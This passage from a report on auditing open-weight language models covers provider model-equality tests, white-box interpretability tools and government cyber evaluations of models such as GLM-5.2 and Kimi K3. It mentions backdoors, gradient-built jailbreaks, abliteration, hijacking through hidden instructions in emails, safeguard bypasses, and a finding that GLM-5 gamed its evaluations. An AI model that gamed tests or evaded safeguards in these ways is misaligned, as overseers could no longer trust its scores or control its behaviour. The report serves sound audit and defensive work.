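1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, for example 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
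2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the provider, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
3. A program counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. It averages these counts within each set of answers and between the two sets.
4. The program combines the averages into a distance: average within the trusted set + average within the provider's set − 2 × average between the sets.
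5. The auditor compares the distance with those that arise by chance when both sets come from the trusted copy.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the provider. If an answer from the trusted copy also matches one from the provider at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and the provider may be running something else.

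In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, meaning it typically caught about three in four. Watermarking slightly changes a model's word choices so that software can recognize its text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few auditors would care about that difference.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, spending less than $1 in API charges on each set of prompts, and found that 11 did not match Meta's weights at either 16 or 32 bits. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI passed every test. The researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, and say that the company did not learn of the work before publication.

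A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the change matters. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two deployments explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were. An added system prompt can also cause a failure when the weights are correct. Parikh cites *AgentProv*, which found that the test rejected 67% of such deployments.

The bigger difficulty is that the comparison needs answers from a trusted copy of the model, and auditors often turn to a provider because they can't run the model themselves. Gao and colleagues ran the formal test on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but compared providers of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only with one another. Running Kimi K3 on eight B300s for a day costs about $1,300 at Spheron's November price. Once that server works, an auditor might as well run the whole of a short audit on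 it. The comparison makes more sense before a long audit, or if somebody publishes reference answers for everyone to use, as Gao and colleagues did for five models.

### Newer tests and what they require

Two later methods get more information from each answer, but still need a trusted local copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the provider and many from the local model. It ranks the provider's answer among the local ones by how likely the local model was to choose its words. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts spread evenly from bottom to top. The prompts look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognize the test and switch to the real model.

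*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) checks the provider's answer token by token. The auditor sends a prompt at temperature zero, then feeds the prompt and the answer into the trusted copy to see which token the copy would have chosen at each position. The copy processes the whole answer in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it. Small hardware differences cause some disagreement, so the auditor first measures how much occurs in deployments known to be correct. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the same model, and 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The method can also check answers at higher temperatures, but only if the provider lets the auditor set the random seed.

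Other tests need no copy of the model, but they check something narrower. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model can turn such a near-tie into a clear preference, so the auditor repeats these prompts later to see whether the mix of answers has changed. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only a model's outputs. It can show that a deployment changed during an audit, but not that the deployment matched the released weights at the start.

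Parikh's test identifies which model is running by prompting it for one-word answers, with requests such as "Name a smell", and comparing the results with the answers that 94 known models tend to give. With forty answers, the test identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. Of the 96 endpoints that Parikh could score, 92 matched the advertised model.

One of the four exceptions was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its responses to questions about its identity named Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider insisted that it was running Meta's official release, but within a week of Parikh's report the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. Before that, Parikh had sent ten requests for Maverick without specifying a provider, and OpenRouter had routed four of them to this endpoint. An auditor who did the same could have published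 a safety score based on a mixture of Google's and Meta's models.

A second exception, an endpoint for Kimi K2.5, was probably serving the right model with reasoning turned off. The other two are unresolved. A match suggests that an endpoint serves the right model but doesn't confirm its settings, since 18 of the 92 matching endpoints still differed measurably from other providers of the same model.

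None of these methods can guarantee that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers of closed models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test works reliably against a provider determined to cheat, and suggests hardware that can certify which program and weights it is running. But most of the faults with a known cause look like mistakes, such as Azure's old engine or a lost reasoning setting. Existing tests can catch many of these if the auditor has a trustworthy reference to compare against.

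### Keeping test questions private

Even a faithful provider receives every question the auditor sends. If secret questions later enter a model's training data, the model may memorize the answers, and its future scores will be too high.

The developer's own API is the obvious reference, but it often has the weaker data security that Epoch AI warns about, and the developer has the most to gain from seeing the questions. This doesn't show that any developer has trained on an evaluator's questions, but an auditor would have no easy way to find out if one had.

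A partial solution is for the auditor to send public questions to both the developer and another provider. If the scores are similar, the auditor then sends the secret questions to the other provider only. On a test as short as GPQA-Diamond, a gap of several points can be due to chance, so this comparison would catch only large faults. A dishonest provider could also recognize the public questions and handle them differently. The second provider still sees the secret questions, as does OpenRouter if the auditor goes through it.

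The developer's API may also behave differently from the weights it released. For example, Moonshot's API repairs the names of earlier tool calls before passing them to K2. Parikh could not determine whether Mistral's API was serving Mistral Small 3.2 or a newer model under that name.

### When no provider hosts the model

Providers host a tiny fraction of published models. *AgentProv* found 358 entries in OpenRouter's catalog and could match 127 of them to a release on Hugging Face, while an analysis of Hugging Face's model cards covered 159,000 models. Even if other companies hosted ten times as many open models as OpenRouter lists, the share would be below 1%. This is a rough estimate, and many of the 159,000 are minor models that nobody would audit.

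Far more providers host famous models. At the end of 2025, 23 of the 29 providers that Li, He and colleagues observed offered DeepSeek V3 or R1. But the exact version an auditor needs can be harder to find than the model family. Fewer providers offered the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen than the base versions. Modified copies, including those that someone may have backdoored or stripped of safeguards, are probably the least likely to have a host.

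Hosting can also end before an audit is finished. Granite 4.1 8B and Hermes 4 70B became unavailable on OpenRouter before Parikh had finished collecting answers. Gao and colleagues tested Anyscale's endpoints shortly before the company withdrew them in August 2024, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

If nobody hosts a model, an auditor can run it themselves, wait for a host, or test a related version and limit the conclusions to that version. Auditors can often run small models themselves, so the main problem is large models that nobody hosts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, compared the family with five other open-weight models, including K3, all run on the researchers' own servers. Few independent auditors have servers large enough to do this.

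A model's license can also discourage companies from hosting it. TechInformed reports that K3's license requires some companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The license exempts internal use, which it defines as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. An auditor who publishes K3's answers might not meet that definition, but would not normally be selling access to the model either. The terms are therefore more likely to affect auditors indirectly, by reducing their choice of providers.

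There is little evidence that this has happened. Umans was selling access to K3 five days after the weights came out, and Parikh could reach the model through OpenRouter in September. Neither fact shows how many companies signed an agreement or decided not to host K3 because of one. Counting hosts wouldn't settle the question, because K3 needs at least eight of the largest GPUs, which alone would keep many companies from offering it.

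## Tests that need access to the model's internals

Even a provider that runs a model faithfully returns only its text and, in some cases, token probabilities. Some tests need more:

- Reading activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is lying, for example. The auditor can also change the activations and see how the answer changes.
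- Computing gradients, which show how a small change to each number in a calculation would affect the result. Auditors use them to search for inputs that make a model fail.
- Fine-tuning the model to find out what it could do after someone else has modified it.

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but researchers rarely seem to use this option. CSET found no examples in its main sample of papers on closed models, and a separate search turned up eight.

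### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are too weak a basis for a thorough audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to an unusual phrase.

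Gradients make the search for attacks more efficient. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to build prompts against an open model, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient methods. But gradient methods find different failures, because they often produce gibberish-looking strings that a person would be unlikely to write.

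They also give an example of testing for sycophancy, in which an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With the weights, the auditor can train a probe to tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than transcripts that show no flattery, though a probe can also fail because the model stores the information in a form the probe can't read.

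A professional algorithm auditor disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, such as Black patients whom a health algorithm treats badly. In the auditor's view, engineers should find the cause, and an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. The auditor also denies that audits require guessing at inputs, because they can use all the available historical data on how the system treated real people.

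This reply is convincing for systems that already make decisions about people. But a newly released open-weight model has no record of past decisions, and historical data would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since one standard test can cover many different systems and is easy to repeat. To decide how much more access is needed, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a starting presumption, for example that the model doesn't discriminate, and an acceptable rate of false alarms, then works out what evidence would overturn the presumption and whether queries could supply it. They consider full access often unnecessary. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues fit this view, since deeper access helped little in measuring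 bias but a lot in detecting deception.

Publishing a model's weights largely removes the need to protect trade secrets, which is one reason to limit an auditor's access. It also strengthens the case for fine-tuning tests, because anyone can modify the model. Casper and colleagues (2026) report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Auditors learn little about those versions from a black-box test of the original release. The main remaining argument against white-box tests of open-weight models is the work and expense of running them.

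### Why white-box tests are harder to run

Inference engines are built to return text quickly, and most of their users never need the activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) noted that vLLM and two similar engines offered only black-box access. Adding white-box access is difficult partly because vLLM processes tokens from many requests together. Software that reads the activations has to work out which rows belong to which request, or it will attribute one prompt's activations to another.

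The amount of data is also a problem. Kimi K3 passes 7,168 numbers per token between layers. At 16 bits each, saving them for all 93 layers would take about 1.3 MB per token, or 133 GB for an agent transcript of 100,000 tokens. Auditors therefore usually have to choose a few layers or tokens in advance.

Fast attention kernels save memory by never building the full table of attention probabilities, which measure how much each token draws on every earlier one. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that table has 100 million entries for each attention head, and a layer has many heads. An auditor who wants to read the full table has to switch to a slower implementation.

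Research code also depends on the names and output formats of a model's layers, which vary between models and can change. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h" and Llama's are under "model.layers". Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a more dangerous problem, in which older code still runs but gives wrong results. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple, a short list whose first item held the activations, but from version 4.54 of Transformers they return the activations directly. Older code that takes the first item now gets the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. An auditor who meant to alter 32 prompts at once would alter only one, without seeing an error message. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

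Computing gradients takes much more memory than inference. When a model only generates text, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. To compute a gradient, the software has to work backward from the output through every layer, so it must keep the activations or recalculate them.

Full fine-tuning also requires storing a gradient for every parameter and the optimizer's running averages. A common setup takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with two for inference at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 TB, which would fill 81 H100s before counting activations, while its 16-bit weights alone need 11. Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB, or 20 servers with eight B300s each.

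Auditors can avoid most of this expense with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They still need enough memory for the whole model and its activations. A test with LoRA might also underestimate what a better-funded group could do by retraining every parameter.

### How the research tools attach to a model

TransformerLens is one of the main libraries for studying how language models work internally. Until 2026, it used its own implementation of every model, so the same research code worked on all of them. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the biggest difficulty with this design was adding new models. Someone had to rewrite each new architecture to fit the library, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could introduce a bug.

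Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps Hugging Face's code and attaches to it through an adapter. Larson says it supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 was released. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, contributors add an architecture by writing an adapter that defines the model's configuration, a map from its components to the library's standard names, and any conversions needed to reshape the weights. Tests then compare the results with those from the original Hugging Face model.

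TransformerLens 3.0 was less ready for the largest models. At launch, its new loading method did not support splitting a model across several GPUs or loading a quantized one. Larson hoped to add both within three months, but multi-GPU loading is "still being worked out", according to TransformerLens' migration guide. K3 mixes attention with other kinds of layers, and Larson called the support for such models a rough proof of concept.

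Upgrading TransformerLens can also change an auditor's measurements. Earlier versions rescaled and centered some of the weights by default, which leaves the model's predictions essentially the same but changes the activations. Version 3.0 loads the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. A probe trained on activations from version 2 could therefore give wrong results in version 3.

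NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, wraps a model's existing code and works with any PyTorch model. The auditor specifies in a few lines of code which values to read or change, and NNsight carries out those instructions as the model runs. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B completes the phrase "The truth is the" while the code sets three neurons in one layer to a fixed value. The change reverses the meaning of the answer, so the model might write "lie" instead of "truth".

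An auditor can use NNsight on a new architecture without an adapter, but has to learn that architecture's layer names and output formats. NDIF's *nnsight* shows that the library can also compute gradients and work with vLLM.

Dumas built nnterp to give NNsight standard names for the parts of a model, so that "layers_output[5]" means the same thing in GPT-2 and Llama. It has been tested on 26 model classes, including those for gpt-oss, Qwen3 and GLM-4's mixture-of-experts version, but none for DeepSeek or Kimi. If nnterp doesn't recognize a model, the user supplies a list that matches the model's names to the standard ones. Reading attention probabilities requires extra code for each architecture and did not yet work for gpt-oss.

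Whenever nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the right shape and that changing an activation affects the answer. These checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. Dumas warns that they are sanity checks and may miss subtle bugs.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

All three libraries still need a machine that can hold the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), from the same team as NNsight, lets researchers use a shared machine. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that Northeastern developed the system with a national supercomputing center at the University of Illinois.

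1. The researcher writes an experiment in NNsight and adds the setting "remote=True".
2. NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF without sending any weights.
3. NDIF runs them on a copy of the model that is already in memory and that other researchers are using too.
4. NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

The researcher doesn't have to wait for the model to load, and the large internal values stay on NDIF's machines. In tests with Meta's older OPT models, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that remote runs were faster than runs on their own cluster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

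Access is free with registration. NDIF's *NNsight* lists several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says that users can request others. The largest model it features is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take about half as much memory as K3's. An auditor still has to rent servers if the model is too large for NDIF or if secret test questions can't be shared with an outside host. In the second case, an institution with enough GPUs could instead run its own copy of NDIF's public code.

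### White-box tests inside a fast engine

*vLLM-Lens* describes a plugin AISI has released for reading and changing activations inside vLLM. The plugin's developers had found that other tools could not run the largest models, could not spread them over several servers, or were far too slow. Researchers often generated answers in vLLM and then switched to Transformers to study the activations.

vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of other tools by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving the activations from one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as Transformers, 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, and only about 20% slower than vLLM with no activations saved. They ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had optimized the plugin, so the results may favor it. A newer version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9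 times as long on four.

The plugin also works on very large models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The test took less than four and a half minutes on 16 H100s. This is good evidence that size alone no longer rules out tests that read activations, at least for auditors who can get 16 GPUs. The developers report only running times, so the test doesn't show how well the probes detected lies.

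vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, so it can't replace NNsight for tests that need attention probabilities or gradients. Its developers say that coding agents can add other access points fairly easily, and Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters. Auditors may soon spend much less time attaching tools to new models.

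### Which models researchers study

CSET's study is the best source on how researchers have used open weights. CSET chose eight model families that were popular on Hugging Face and had performed well on its leaderboard. For each family, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named the family in their title or abstract. It kept the papers whose work required the weights.

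| Model family | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100 | 66 |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 58 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 49 |
| Falcon | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen | 35 | 11 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 | 11 | 6 |

Of the 258 papers that needed the weights (242 without duplicates), 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. In the 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did little besides send prompts. The comparison illustrates what open weights make possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common white-box work is because CSET left out papers that only prompted an open model.

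Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-2 account for 223 of the 258 papers. Their share of all research may differ, because CSET picked the families in advance and reviewed no more than 100 papers on each. CSET also acknowledges that its sample underrepresents models from outside the United States. Newer families had less time to attract citations, and researchers may well use Qwen much more now.

Most of the models CSET studied have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they can run on one or a few GPUs. CSET notes that this makes them attractive to researchers with little computing power.

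Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers from a 2024 survey of the field. For each paper, they recorded the largest open model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available for at least part of that time.

They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be partly responsible. However, researchers also have good scientific reasons to choose small models, which are quick to experiment on and have earlier results to build on. The survey also predates tools such as vLLM-Lens. Neither study counts safety audits separately, so the figures describe the wider field and may not hold for audits.

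Safety researchers can cover a much wider range of model sizes if they stay with well-supported families. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced software for estimating how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes without its safeguards. The paper tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, for their biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, how often they refused requests, and the quality of their writing. Both families use conventional designs that the standard tools support.

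### Do results from small models carry over?

Small models can be a poor guide to the dangerous capabilities of large ones. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the difference in these capabilities between models with and without safeguards grew with model size. An auditor who tested only the small versions would probably have underestimated the danger of the largest one. The result comes from two model families, so it is weaker evidence about models with a different design or training.

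Some behavior may not appear in small models. vLLM-Lens cites work by Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being tested, but did not find the same behavior in smaller models. The cause could be size, but it could also be training, since the large models came from developers with their own methods. In either case, an auditor who studied only the smaller models would have missed the behavior.

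An auditor may be able to reuse a method from a small model on a large one even when a particular finding doesn't carry over. For example, the auditor can develop a probe on the small model and then train a new one the same way on the large model, as long as the two have comparable internal values. This is harder with K3 because its Kimi Delta Attention layers don't produce the usual table of attention probabilities. Its later layers also use saved results from earlier layers, so a probe that reads only the residual stream could miss some of the information those later layers use.

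## How hosting has shaped government evaluations

CAISI and AISI are probably the outside testers best equipped to run the largest open-weight models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that has since renamed it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's work includes evaluating American and foreign systems and looking for security flaws such as backdoors. Both institutes write their own tests, and CAISI rents the same kinds of GPUs that commercial hosting companies use. Even so, hosting limited what the two could test when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026.

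### How CAISI runs an open-weight model

CAISI (2026) outlined its setup in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on May 1 and gave more detail in its July report on GLM-5.2. The procedure has four steps.

1. CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face.
2. It serves the model on GPUs that it rents in the cloud. It used H200s and B200s for V4 Pro, and H200s, B200s and B300s for GLM-5.2.
3. It applies the developer's recommended settings, including those for context length, maximum output, temperature, system prompt, reasoning effort and whether to keep earlier reasoning.
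4. It runs a benchmark for which the developer has published a score, and checks that it gets the same result.

The last step is a conformance test, in which CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond for V4 Pro, and Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition for GLM-5.2. AISI's July analysis of the same two models doesn't mention such a check, but AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because AISI didn't try to maximize their performance.

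The check helped CAISI defend a less favorable result for V4 Pro than DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek's tests put the model about level with closed models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek could have blamed the gap on a faulty deployment, but the matching GPQA-Diamond score makes a general fault unlikely.

The GPQA-Diamond score is weaker evidence about tool use, and two of the tests on which V4 Pro lagged require it to act as an agent. In PortBench, it translates programs into another programming language, and in CTF-Archive, it solves hacking puzzles. A broken tool-call parser could lower both scores without affecting GPQA-Diamond. However, V4 Pro also scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, another agent test, so most of its tool calls must have worked.

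### Why CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 8 bits

GLM-5.2 is available in 16 bits and in an 8-bit format called FP8. CAISI tested the FP8 version because, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its users.

The choice also saves hardware, although CAISI doesn't give this as a reason. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3. At 8 bits, the weights take about 753 GB and fit on eight H200s with about 375 GB free. At 16 bits, they take about 1,506 GB, which is too much for eight H200s and would leave only 30 GB free on eight B200s.

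CAISI did not test these models through APIs from Z.ai, DeepSeek or any other company. It warns that tests through those services may give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". For example, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added three protections to GLM-5.3: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

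In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and several Claude models with their developers' filters on, as the public uses them, and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone who downloaded it would run it. The comparison therefore indicates what each release lets a user do, but it can't separate the effect of a model's training from that of a company's filters.

### What a matching score leaves unchecked

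A deployment that reproduces the developer's GPQA-Diamond score almost certainly has the right weights and model code. Its chat template must be at least roughly right, and its output limit must be long enough for the model to finish reasoning. A serious fault in any of these would usually lower the score by many points.

Smaller faults can go undetected. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's test, with a standard error of two points, so a fault that lowered the score by three points could pass unnoticed. On AIME, a single question is worth more than three points. CAISI doesn't say how close a match it required.

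Z.ai had published no scores for GLM-5.2 on refusals, resistance to hijacking or cyber capability, so CAISI had no published safeguard results to compare with its own. Capability scores are a poor substitute because compression can weaken refusals without lowering quality, as Kadadekar found. That happened mostly in 4-bit versions, so FP8 probably changed GLM-5.2's refusals little, but only comparing how the two versions respond to harmful requests could confirm this.

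Some of CAISI's safeguard results are still convincing because they support one another. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in ten agent tasks of up to 300 turns each. A faulty chat template that weakened refusals in the agent tasks would probably have weakened them on the 30 direct requests too.

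In the hijacking tests, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but a deployment that lost tool calls would produce the same result, because the agent could not carry out the attacker's instructions even if it tried. CAISI also used an automated system that kept designing new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This implies that some attacks succeeded, so its tool calls were probably working.

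CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not test the model after abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights to stop it from refusing. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The report also doesn't describe a search for backdoors. CAISI doesn't say whether time, hosting or its priorities explain these omissions.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

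Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The weights were still private, so CAISI couldn't start by downloading them from Hugging Face, as it usually does. The institutes write that they ran "a selective set of cyber evaluations" due to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but they don't explain those specifics or list the tests they left out.

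The published results come from two tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | not given as a figure |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
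| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The results don't include AISI's 70 short hacking tasks or CAISI's 285-puzzle CTF-Archive, although the institutes used these tests on GLM-5.2 for reports published the same month.

The institutes also estimated K3's overall cyber capability, using a method based on item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for school exams, in which some questions are harder than others. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and relates them with one formula:

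probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 for overall capability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

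This method can compare models that have taken different tests, so the institutes could place K3 on their chart with ExploitBench alone. The other models' estimates used more tasks from more areas of hacking, so K3's confidence interval, the range likely to contain its true ability, is wider. If all 326 tasks in ExploitBench and CTF-Archive were equally informative, an interval based on 41 of them would be nearly three times as wide as one based on the full set.

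The interval reflects the small number of tasks, but not the chance that K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking V8 compared with other targets. In CAISI's tests for the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 looked about equally capable on ExploitBench, where they were less than three points apart, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 points on CTF-Archive.

K3 probably does rank above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but the size of its lead is uncertain. K3 scored about eight points higher, and the network attack put the two models in the same order. However, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, and the institutes don't explain the difference.

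Hosting casts less doubt on the assessment's finding about safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. If a host's filters were active during the tests, K3 complied despite them, and someone running the released weights would face fewer obstacles. If K3 had refused, the result would have been much harder to apply to the released weights, because the refusals might have come from the host.

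### No fuller assessment of K3

AISI said in its July analysis that it intended to test K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. The institutes updated their joint assessment on August 12, sixteen days after Moonshot released the weights. In the update, they still call the results preliminary and still base the overall estimate on ExploitBench alone.

In early December, NIST's list of the center's publications included no fuller assessment of K3, and AISI doesn't appear to have published one either. Both may have tested the model further without announcing it.

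An inability to run K3 seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than four months. vLLM and SGLang supported the model from the day its weights were released. It fits on eight B300 GPUs, and CAISI had already rented B300s for GLM-5.2.

The institutes may simply have moved on to a stronger model. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. K3 held that position only briefly, because Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 18 days after K3's weights came out. Z.ai's model card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for K3.

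### GLM-5.3 and the two-week wait

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch, for reasons unrelated to any auditor's hosting. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

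CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17, about 20 days after the weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

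On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits. It found that this ability had more than doubled since the previous model, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai makes the same claim on its model card, which lists ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

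GLM-5.3 was probably easy for these institutes to host. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to post-training. A team that had served GLM-5.2 in June could probably reuse most of its setup but would still have to check the new settings. For example, GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and Z.ai tells testers to keep the highest one when reproducing its scores.

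### Delays and scope compared

Two earlier CAISI evaluations help show what is normal. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and is the broadest of the group, with 19 benchmarks. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December.

| Model | Launch | Weights public | Assessment published | Time from weights to publication | Scope |
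|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 2025 | 2025 | September 30, 2025 (CAISI) | varies by model | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 (CAISI) | 36 days | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 (CAISI) | a month at most | Nine capability benchmarks, cost |
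| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 (CAISI) | 31 days | Nine capability benchmarks, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 (AISI and CAISI) | 4 days before the weights | One exploit benchmark, one simulated network, a finding on safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | about August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 (CAISI) | about 20 days | Cyber capability |
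| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | about August 28, 2026 | October 30, 2026 (Japan) | about 9 weeks | Exploit development |

AISI's July analysis isn't in the table because it compares models released months apart, so its date is a poor guide to how long each model took to test.

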